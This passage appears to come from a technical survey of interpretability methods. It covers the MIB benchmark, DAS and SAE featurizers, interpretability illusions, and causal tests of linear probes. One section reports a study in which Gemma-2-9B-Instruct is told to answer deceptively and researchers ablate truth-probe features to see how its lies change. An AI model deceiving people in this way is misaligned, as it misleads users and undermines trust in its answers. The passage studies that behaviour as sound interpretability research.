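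Gemma-2 answers 70.5% of the RAVEL questions correctly and Llama-3.1 answers 66.5%. Both are below MIB's usual target of 75%, so the filter that keeps only correctly answered questions removes many examples.

### The 2025 results

A feature that has no effect on the answer can still get a fairly high IIA, because some swaps should leave the answer unchanged. MIB's tables don't report a score for such a feature. Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured one in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* by swapping random subspaces with as many dimensions as the DAS baseline. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

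| Variable and model | Random | Full vector | DBM | DBM + PCA | DBM + SAE | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, MCQA, Gemma-2 | 33 (33) | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Position, MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 33 (33) | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Position, MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 33 (33) | 49 (99) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 78 (100) |
| Position, ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 33 (33) | 43 (74) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
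| Position, ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 33 (33) | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 61 (62) | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 50 (51) | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 55 (55) | 45 (56) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 62 (70) |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 62 (62) | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
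| Country, Llama-3.1 | 51 (51) | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 56 (57) | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 26 (26) | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 26 (26) | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

The floors follow from the design of the pairs. For position, one of the three kinds of counterfactual changes only the letters, so a useless feature scores a third. For RAVEL, half the pairs test another attribute, and the floor is highest for continent, probably because two cities are often on the same continent. The mean of 64% for continent is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, and the 49% for country is slightly below the score of a random subspace.

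At each layer, Mueller and colleagues try a few token positions and keep the best one. The best layer's score indicates whether the variable can be isolated at any layer, and the mean across layers indicates how consistently the method isolates it. A low mean doesn't always reflect a weak method, since a variable may not exist before the layer that computes it. The best layer's score is the maximum of several dozen scores, so chance inflates it somewhat, especially on MCQA, which has 50 test examples.

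The best-layer score is nearly useless for the answer letter. Swapping the whole vector at the last token of the last layer must transfer the answer, because the logits depend on nothing else, so the full vector scores 99 or 100% in its best layer on every multiple-choice task. The mean across layers is more informative. On MCQA in Gemma-2, for example, it is 61% for the full vector and 95% for DAS.

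DAS has the highest mean on 17 of the 18 combinations of model and variable that MIB scores by IIA. The exception is the carry in Gemma-2, where every method does poorly. DAS's largest lead is for the answer letter on MCQA in Qwen-2.5, where it averages 86% and the next best method, DBM, averages 46%. For position on MCQA it leads by 11 to 18 points, and it also does well on the most demanding pairs, in which both the position and the letters change. Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS at one layer of Gemma-2 and looked at 44 such pairs. On 77% of them, the network output the letter that the base prompt has at the counterfactual's position, which is the correct result for a position feature. Swapping the full vector at the same place produced that letter on 46%.

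IOI needs a different score. Mueller and colleagues separate two variables in GPT-2 Small, the position of the repeated name and its identity, and predict the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal

Each signal is +1 if the variable still matches the base input and −1 if the swap has inverted it. The prediction is 2.82 with no swap, 1.29 if only the name changes and −1.19 if only the position changes. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

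| Method | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 16.19 | 5.39 |
| Random subspace | 5.87 | 3.69 |
| Full vector | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| DBM | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DBM + PCA | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

The evidence is good for position, though the choice of method hardly matters once the researcher has the right heads. The evidence for the name is much weaker. An error of 2.08 corresponds to about 1.4 logits, which is nearly as large as the 1.5-logit change that inverting the name should cause in the logit difference. Muratore and Mathis also couldn't reproduce the 2.08 score. Their run of DAS got 2.93, which is worse than swapping the full vector.

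### The missing carry

The carry scores depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Half of MIB's addition pairs are random, and the swap should change the answer in about half of those. The other half always change the carry and keep much else the same, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. A feature whose swap never changes the answer therefore scores about 25%, and Gemma-2 scores barely above that.

Llama-3.1 scores higher, with 65% in its best layer, but its success comes from the designed pairs. In the pair 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, setting the carry to 0 in the first sum changes its answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to the second. A feature that encodes the tens digit of the answer would therefore pass without representing the carry. Mueller and colleagues think DAS found such a feature, since it fails on the random pairs. A tens-digit feature would pass nearly all of the designed pairs and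 about a tenth of the random ones, scoring roughly 55% overall, so the 65% is only weak evidence that the feature represents the carry.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may store it in a form that linear methods cannot isolate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. They used DAS in Llama-3.1 to look for the inputs and result of a sum instead of the carry. Just before the layer 18 MLP block, they could isolate the inputs of sums about months, weekdays and hours with IIA above 95%. After that block, IIA for the inputs fell and IIA for the result rose to about 100%. Results for ordinary addition were similar.

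The model appears to represent numbers as angles on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 + 5 is 252 + 180 = 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which represents 2. This gives the correct ones digit without a carry, and a circle with a longer period can represent the larger part of the sum. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 of the block's 14,336 neurons that perform this addition, in separate groups for different periods. They didn't test for a carry, but adding by rotation doesn't obviously require one. If the network doesn't compute a carry, the IIA is low because the causal model is wrong, and a better featurizer would not help.

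### The case for sparse autoencoders

SAE features have a lower mean score than plain neurons (the raw entries of the hidden vector) in all 16 comparisons that MIB allows, by about 7 points on average. In the best layer, SAE features score higher in three comparisons, by one point each. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not provide better units for known causal variables than neurons do.

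The usual defence of SAEs is that comparing them with DAS is unfair. DAS builds its directions for the variable under test, using the causal model's answers as labels. An SAE learns from ordinary text without labels and has to represent every concept in the model. DAS also can't be run without first knowing which variables to look for. Mueller and colleagues partly accept this defence. They call it unsurprising that DAS, the only method with supervised features, performs best, and they treat it as an upper reference point for the others.

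This explains why SAEs do worse than DAS, but not why they do no better than neurons. Neurons weren't trained for the variable either, and DBM uses the same labels to select SAE features and neurons.

The way the swap works may partly explain this. An SAE never rebuilds a hidden vector exactly, so Mueller and colleagues keep the base input's reconstruction error and add it back after the swap. Any part of the variable that the SAE missed therefore keeps its base value. The position scores fit this explanation. In the best layer for MCQA in Gemma-2, swapping the full vector scores 77% and swapping SAE features only 65%, so the vector contains information that the chosen features do not transfer. The mask may also have missed some relevant features, since it had to select from thousands of candidates using only 110 training questions. But SAEs do no better than neurons on RAVEL either, where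 training data is plentiful.

MIB's result covers two public collections of SAEs, GemmaScope and LlamaScope, and a few variables that people chose in advance. It provides little evidence about whether SAEs are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), tests more uses of SAEs. It measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations with few active features, whether people or models can describe the features in words, and whether individual features detect known concepts. It also includes interventions, such as changing one attribute in RAVEL or removing unwanted knowledge. But SAEBench is designed for choosing between SAEs, so a high rank on it does not show that an SAE is better than neurons or DAS.

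### Later entries

Three later groups of methods have scores on Llama-3.1. The table again gives the mean score and, in brackets, the best layer's score. The mixture model has only best-layer scores.

| Variable | DBM + SAE | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear | Mixture model | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 64 (72) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) | (81.6) | 64 (77) |
| Country | 50 (57) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) | (62.8) | 54 (63) |
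| Language | 55 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) | (67.3) | 60 (67) |
| Position, MCQA | 58 (65) | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) | (70.5) | 80 (91) |
| Carry | 38 (55) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – | – | 52 (64) |

The orthogonal and non-linear methods both extend DAS and come from the only team that entered this track of the 2025 shared task. According to Arad and colleagues, the non-linear version passes the features through a small neural network during training, while the orthogonal version applies only tanh, a simple squashing function. Both improve the RAVEL means by 8 to 12 points, the largest advance on these tasks since MIB appeared. The orthogonal method does as well as the non-linear one, so the extra network adds little. On the carry variable, the orthogonal method only matches DAS, and the non-linear method has no score.

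Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, offer an alternative to SAEs that also learns its features without labels. Their mixture of factor analyzers divides the space of activations into regions. Each region *k* has a centre μ(*k*) and a few directions *W*(*k*) along which activations in it tend to vary:

*h* ≈ μ(*k*) + *W*(*k*)*z*

The model represents an activation by its region and its position within that region. DBM then selects the centres and directions that carry the variable. This method outperforms SAE features on all eight variables that Shafran and colleagues tested in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and outperforms DBM applied to neurons on five of them. It even slightly outperforms DAS on the continent variable in both models.

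These results weaken the explanation that SAEs do badly because they have no labels. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the SAEs learned from general text, whereas Shafran and colleagues fitted their model to MIB's training data. They also compare their own scores on the validation split with MIB's published scores.

Restricting DBM to the regions' centres barely changes the RAVEL scores in Gemma-2, but it lowers the score for position in MCQA from 80% to 39%, not far above the random floor of 33%. A city's continent seems to depend on which region the activation is in, while the position of an answer seems to depend on finer differences within a region, so one kind of feature may not suit every variable.

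Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), Muratore and Mathis's own method, keeps DAS's linear subspace but changes the training labels. The researcher supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do to them, rather than a program that solves the task. For position, the list is the four option letters in order. Suppose the letters are X, C, P and A, and the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.05 each. Dividing by the total of 0.85 gives 0.06, 0.82, 0.06 and 0.06 for the four positions. PSI trains the subspace so that, after a swap, the base prompt's probabilities match those measured on the counterfactual prompt, position by position.

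PSI therefore needs neither curated pairs nor correct answers as training targets, although the runs on MIB still used correct answers to filter the data. Much of PSI's lead over DAS on several multiple-choice variables comes from more training. With equal training at one layer of Gemma-2, PSI scored 90.2% and DAS 91.7%. PSI scores below DAS throughout RAVEL, where the model spreads its probability over many names, which makes its own answers a poor training target.

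The PSI results also show that IIA, as MIB computes it, favors features that lead to the right answer, which are not always the features that best track what the model is doing. Muratore and Mathis trained two subspaces on ARC questions, including those that Gemma-2 gets wrong. One used PSI's labels and the other used correct answers as labels. They then checked whether the swap transferred the model's wrong answer in 111 test pairs where it had answered the counterfactual question wrongly. It did so in 86% of cases with PSI's labels and 72% with correct answers. But the subspace trained on correct answers had the slightly higher official score, 71.5% against 70.0%.

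### Dormant routes

All these methods except the full vector search for features that produce the predicted output. A search of this kind may create an effect that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how. They combine two perpendicular directions:

- A disconnected direction, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on anything later in the network.
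- A dormant direction, which would change the output if something activated it but has the same value on both inputs.

Neither direction usefully carries the variable, but the direction halfway between them, *v* = (disconnected + dormant)/√2, passes the swap test. Suppose the disconnected coordinate is −2 on the base input and 2 on the counterfactual, and the dormant coordinate is 0 on both.

| Run | Disconnected | Dormant |
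|---|---|---|
| Base input | −2 | 0 |
| Counterfactual input | 2 | 0 |
| Base input after swapping along *v* | 0 | 2 |
| Base input after swapping both coordinates | 2 | 0 |

Swapping along *v* sets the dormant coordinate to 2, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. The inputs differ along the disconnected direction, and the swap turns that difference into a change along the dormant direction, which affects the output.

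The hidden units of an MLP block are especially vulnerable. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them in each block, and they affect the rest of the network only through an output of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space therefore have no effect on the rest of the network. In IOI, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They found the same effect in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer that does not store it.

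Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the layer really does contain two features whose effects normally cancel out, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DAS, argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad and would also reject explanations that seem sensible. They attributed the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The two sides hold fairly similar views of DAS itself. Atticus Geiger, who led the work on DAS, is a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the Makelov paper, and the original version already included a residual-stream direction that DAS had identified correctly.

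Two controls follow from the algebra. The first is to swap the full vector at the same place. If that has no effect but swapping one direction does, as in the last two rows of the table, the direction is suspect. The second is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. A real feature should keep its effect. In the example, the swap does nothing because only the dormant part remains, and it has the same value on both inputs.

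MIB is less exposed to the problem than work on MLP hidden units, because its baselines intervene on the residual stream or, for IOI, on attention heads that an earlier circuit study identified. Many later components read the residual stream, so fewer of its directions go unused. A high IIA there still does not prove that a feature carries the causal variable, and MIB does not require either control.

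### Featurizers that do the work themselves

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a featurizer to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction such as linearity, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm. The proof relies on mild conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different hidden vectors and that the hidden vectors can produce every possible output.

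If every sum has its own hidden vector, a sufficiently flexible featurizer can compute the carry from that vector and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse featurizer can map the result to a hidden vector that makes the network give the desired answer. IIA is then 100%, even if the network never represents a carry.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. With non-linear featurizers, they reached 100% IIA on IOI in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the IOI algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which fail at the task too.

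The obvious remedy is to allow only linear featurizers, as DAS does, but these would miss concepts that networks encode non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that such concepts exist. Mueller and colleagues hope to find the carry variable using more complex features, but a high score from a flexible featurizer would not show that the network has such a variable.

A better remedy is to train the same featurizer on a network with random weights and on a trained network that fails at the task. IIA on the model of interest is evidence about that model only to the extent that it exceeds these scores. Testing featurizers of increasing complexity also helps. Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for perfect IIA on IOI falls as a model trains, so comparing featurizers of different complexity can detect an effect of training.

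The two shared-task methods have no published scores on random networks, and Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before treating the methods' gains as discoveries about the model. The non-linear network is active only during training, so the objection is much weaker if the final swap uses just a linear projection. The objection also applies less to the mixture of factor analyzers, even though that method uses a non-linear division into regions. It learns the regions without using the causal model's answers, so it can't fit them to the variable.

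### Swaps outside the training task

A featurizer that has merely learned its training task should fail when the task changes, which makes transfer a useful control against both objections.

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately on ordinary addition and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They then used the subspaces for both tasks to swap the result of 6 + 8 from an addition prompt into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14, and over all such swaps it was about as accurate as on ordinary month questions. When they swapped the result of a month question into an addition prompt, the model produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Neither subspace had been trained to produce these answers, so the featurizer probably did not supply them.

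Muratore and Mathis ran a similar test on the position variable in Gemma-2. They trained subspaces on questions with capital letters as labels, froze them and changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every trained subspace scored 100%, including DAS. Positions transferred from prompts with digit labels to prompts with capital letters on 92 to 96% of pairs. From capital letters to digits, they transferred on only 45 to 49%, although the model answers 95% of the digit questions correctly. The subspaces therefore carry position in a form that does not depend on the labels, but the model must also use something outside them when the labels are digits.

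## Testing whether a probe reads what the model uses

MIB's causal variable track tests features that researchers trained or selected using the model's outputs. By contrast, researchers fit a probe to hidden vectors and labels without running an intervention, so the probe can predict a property almost perfectly from a direction that has no influence on the model's answers.

### How an accurate probe can miss the mechanism

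A probe may read a correlated property instead of the intended one. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, to distinguish navigation puzzles from logic puzzles. The probes were 100% accurate at all 32 layers. But navigation puzzles contain words like "left" and "forward", and logic puzzles contain "True" and "or", so vocabulary alone was enough to tell them apart.

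A probe may also learn to perform the task, as a flexible featurizer can. For example, it may compute the carried digit in a sum even if the model never does.

A probe may also find information that the model represents but does not use for the behaviour in question. For example, GPT-2 Small might represent the past tense of the apple sentence at "gave", and a probe could recover it, but the tense may have no effect on whether the model predicts Mary or John.

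### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) test for probes that learn the task themselves. Each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, its selectivity is 2 points, and memorised words could explain most of its success.

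A control task does not rule out the other two problems, because a probe can have high selectivity even if it relies on vocabulary or on information the model does not use.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property, removes the probe's direction from the hidden vectors, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe beats chance. If the model behaves the same when run on the reduced vectors, it did not need the linearly readable information at that layer. The main finding, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, is that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

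When amnesic probing removes many directions, it can also remove correlated properties or damage the model generally, so a drop in performance may not mean that the model used the target property. Canby and colleagues argued in 2025 that such interventions should be complete (removing all of the target property) and selective (leaving other properties unchanged).

### A causal test, step by step

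A causal test of a single probe combines these ideas.

1. Train the probe, check its accuracy on new examples, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result *v*.
2. Ablate the direction, *h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*, or swap its value between a base input and a counterfactual input, using the DAS formula with *v* as the only direction.
3. Measure the behaviour that the property should affect.
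4. Repeat the intervention with random directions, scaled to change the hidden vector by the same amount.
5. Measure performance on unrelated tasks, and check that the model still gives valid answers.

Step 4 needs the scaling because directions differ greatly in how much of the hidden vector's squared length they account for. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of it on average. One direction that Zhang and colleagues ablated in BAGEL, another model of text and images, accounted for 47 to 58% in some layers. Removing that much could impair the model whatever the direction encodes.

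In their test on Chameleon-7B, they ablated a direction in the first eight layers and subtracted the change in navigation accuracy from the change in logic accuracy, which gave 15.22 percentage points. For twenty random directions, scaled to remove equally large vectors, this difference averaged −1.88 points with a standard deviation of 3.56. The result for the real direction was therefore (15.22 + 1.88) / 3.56 = 4.8 standard deviations above the random mean.

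As with components, the lack of an effect is weak evidence, because the model may store the property in several directions. Training a new probe after the ablation shows whether the property is still readable.

### Minimal pairs in Pythia models

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applies a test of this kind to 29 tasks in English grammar. Most come from SyntaxGym, an earlier set of syntax tests for language models. Each task consists of minimal pairs, such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". A successful swap makes the model continue the first phrase with "are".

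The score is a log odds-ratio:

effect = log [ *p*(is)/*p*(are) × *p*′(are)/*p*′(is) ]

where *p* is the model's probability before the swap and *p*′ is the probability after it. If the model favors "is" four to one before the swap and "are" four to one afterwards, the effect is log(16), or 2.8. No change gives 0. For each layer, the benchmark takes the word position with the largest average effect, and it then averages over layers.

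The researchers used 400 training and 100 test examples per task, on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Every method had to supply a single direction. Difference-in-means subtracts the average hidden vector of one class from that of the other. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does the same but also corrects for how the activations vary. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction of greatest variance and uses no labels; *k*-means clustering, also without labels, scored about the same as PCA. Each cell gives the effect, then its selectivity:

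| Model | Task accuracy | DAS | Probe | Difference-in-means | PCA | LDA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 62% | 3.94 / 1.84 | 1.16 / 1.38 | 1.04 / 1.24 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.08 |
| 160M | 82% | 7.93 / 2.93 | 3.13 / 3.27 | 2.23 / 2.34 | 1.26 / 1.24 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| 410M | 86% | 10.24 / 3.96 | 3.69 / 4.20 | 3.22 / 3.33 | 2.15 / 2.07 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
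| 1B | 86% | 10.74 / 3.34 | 3.66 / 4.24 | 3.17 / 3.09 | 2.07 / 1.78 | 0.29 / 0.36 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| 6.9B | 89% | 9.95 / 2.48 | 3.42 / 3.79 | 2.91 / 2.85 | 1.81 / 1.50 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

Probes find directions that affect the model's choice of verb. In the largest model, swapping the activation's component along the probe's direction multiplies the odds of the other verb by about 30. The probe's effect triples as model size increases from 14 million to 410 million parameters, then stays roughly level.

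DAS has a far larger effect, but it trains on the model's output and can create effects of its own. To measure this, Arora and colleagues adapted the control task by replacing the correct next words with arbitrary ones, "dog" for one class and "give" for the other. They then subtracted the effect on these words from the effect on the correct ones. The probe's direction doesn't change because the two classes stay the same, but DAS can learn a new direction that makes the model produce "dog". By this measure, the probe is more selective than DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more.

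The problem with DAS is clear in a task where the smallest Pythia model has to choose between "ever" and "never" and is right only 38% of the time. DAS has an effect of 5.50, but the probe and swapping the full vector each have an effect of just 0.10. DAS therefore fails the full-vector control for dormant routes. Its selectivity is 1.13, so the control words remove most but not all of the effect.

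### Equally accurate probes can point in different directions

LDA barely beats a random direction in CausalGym, even though it uses labels. In the benchmark's tuning experiments, L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, raised the probe's effect in Pythia-70M from 1.72 to as much as 2.70. Arora and colleagues left the reason as an open question.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, offer an explanation for a simpler kind of probe, one that predicts a number by linear regression. Ordinary least squares minimises the prediction error alone. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

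weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples. With λ = 0, a direction with almost no variance can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance, and chance alone supplies such covariances.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The model uses one direction and ignores another.

| | Used direction | Ignored direction |
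|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.00011 (typical for chance) |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the probe points mostly along the ignored direction, so a swap along the probe moves the used coordinate only about 5% of the way to its counterfactual value. A real hidden vector may have thousands of ignored directions, which would reduce this percentage further.

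The same weakness probably explains LDA's result, since for two classes LDA gives the same direction as unregularized regression. As the ridge penalty λ grows, the ridge direction approaches the difference-in-means direction.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. The first is a four-layer toy transformer that predicts sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The correct output for every belief about those states is known exactly. The second is Llama-2-7B, given prompts such as a person's name followed by "was born in 19". The researchers swapped the value along the probe's direction between pairs of people and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the other person's. All errors are mean squared errors.

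| Model | Direction | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 90° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both models, the least-squares probe predicts best, but intervening along its direction has no effect. In Llama-2-7B, the intervention leaves the error unchanged at 13.7. Intervening along the ridge probe's direction lowers the typical error from 3.7 decades to 2.7, so even the better direction gives only partial control.

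Overfitting explains some of this in Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares probe's prediction error rises to 0.38 on new people, compared with 0.28 for ridge. It can't explain the result in the toy transformer, where the least-squares probe still predicts about ten times better than ridge on sequences left out of its training but has no causal effect. The usual check of testing probes on new examples would have favored the wrong probe in that model.

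Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the effect of the intervention. This is sensible, but they reported the effect on the same data they used to choose λ, so it is not independent evidence. A stricter test would use separate pairs. Their theory also covers only regression on continuous targets, but most probes are classifiers. CausalGym's tuning results suggest that classifiers have a similar problem.

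Tiwari and colleagues examined probes that separate true from false in Gemma-2-9B. Training accuracy was at least 98% at every strength of regularization, but the unregularized and the most regularized probe shared only about four of their 30 most heavily weighted SAE features. Since probes this accurate can rely on such different features, it makes little sense to ask which ones "the" probe relies on.

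### Detecting a concept and producing it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection with steering, or adding a direction to the hidden vectors to make a concept appear in the output. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer. Each concept had 144 training examples, written with the help of another language model.

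The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0. These are averages over both models:

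| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature selected with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature selected by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |

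Probes detect concepts as well as any other method but steer models worse than almost all of them. Difference-in-means detects concepts equally well and steers more than twice as well as probes, although still poorly. The probe's steering score is close to 0.1 in both models, so using the larger model doesn't improve its steering.

A word-count baseline scores 0.914 on detection without using the model's activations, so high detection scores are weak evidence about how Gemma-2 represents a concept.

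Steering is also a different test from ablation. Steering with a direction may fail to introduce the Golden Gate Bridge into a recipe even if the model uses that direction when the bridge comes up. AxBench's steering scores measure how well a direction controls the model's output, so a low score doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction.

The SAE results depend heavily on how researchers choose the features. Selecting them with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse, so the feature that best detects a concept is not necessarily the best one for producing it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs steer nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from poor selection and labels, though the result does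 not show that SAEs can steer this well without supervision.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A probe's direction can affect a model's behaviour even if most of the features the probe weights heavily do not. Tiwari and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true. Their probe, taken from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

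Researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE once by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, so the overlap is real but small. They then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

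| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's own reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's reading on real inputs | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

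Despite the paper's title, the model does use the direction this probe points in. But inspecting the probe's weights doesn't reliably show which features matter. A feature can align closely with the probe but almost never be active, in which case removing it does nothing. Gradients have a similar flaw, because they measure what a small change in a feature would do, not whether the feature is active. Taking activity into account when choosing features nearly triples the effect of removing them.

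The random control is weaker than it looks because random SAE features are also mostly inactive, so removing them hardly changes the hidden vector. The aligned features make a better comparison. Removing them takes away 13.9% of the vector's length but changes only half as many answers as removing the features high in both rankings, which takes away 5.7%.

Every answer remained a valid "True" or "False", so the interventions did not simply break the model, but they did not make it honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the answer towards "True", which is a narrower role than controlling whether the model lies. These results come from one layer of one model.

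### Similar probe scores, different interventions

Probe accuracy often varies little between models that respond very differently to intervention. Zhang and colleagues avoided the vocabulary problem by probing only navigation puzzles, where a model reads a list of steps and decides whether they lead back to the start. The probe predicted whether the path ended ahead of the start or behind it. It was right 84% of the time in Chameleon-7B and 83% in BAGEL, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Across ten models and variants, accuracy ranged from 83% to 90%.

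The researchers then ablated the direction that separates text from images, using text-only puzzles. BAGEL has two such directions, one from its pathway for understanding images and one from its pathway for generating them.

| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Full probe telling navigation from logic | 100% | At least 99.9% |
| Probe reading only the ablated direction | 100% | 73% |
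| Extra damage to navigation compared with logic | 33.2 points | −7.3 points (no clear effect) |

The full probes succeed equally on Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, but only Chameleon-7B shows selective damage. Ablating BAGEL's image-generation direction did hurt navigation by 16.8 points more than logic, which shows that BAGEL is not immune. Removing 16 directions from its understanding pathway hurt logic more than navigation, so the spatial information there seems to be mixed with more general abilities.

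This comparison has two limitations. First, Zhang and colleagues ablated a different direction from the one their full probes found, so the experiment does not test those probes directly. Second, Chameleon-7B's navigation accuracy fell from 42.0% to 14.4% on questions with two possible answers. A model that had lost only spatial information could still get about half right by guessing. The lower score suggests that many answers became invalid or systematically wrong, and counting the valid answers, as the truth-probe study did, would help show which.

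A direction can also have a large causal effect even when a probe reads little from it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, ablating the text-image direction had an effect far outside the range of 100 random directions. But a probe reading only that direction distinguished navigation from logic 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Choosing directions by how well they separate the tasks would have missed this one. A probe can find information that doesn't reach the model's answer. In Emu3, the full probe found where the path ended in 90% of cases, but the model answered only 12 to 18% of the same puzzles correctly.

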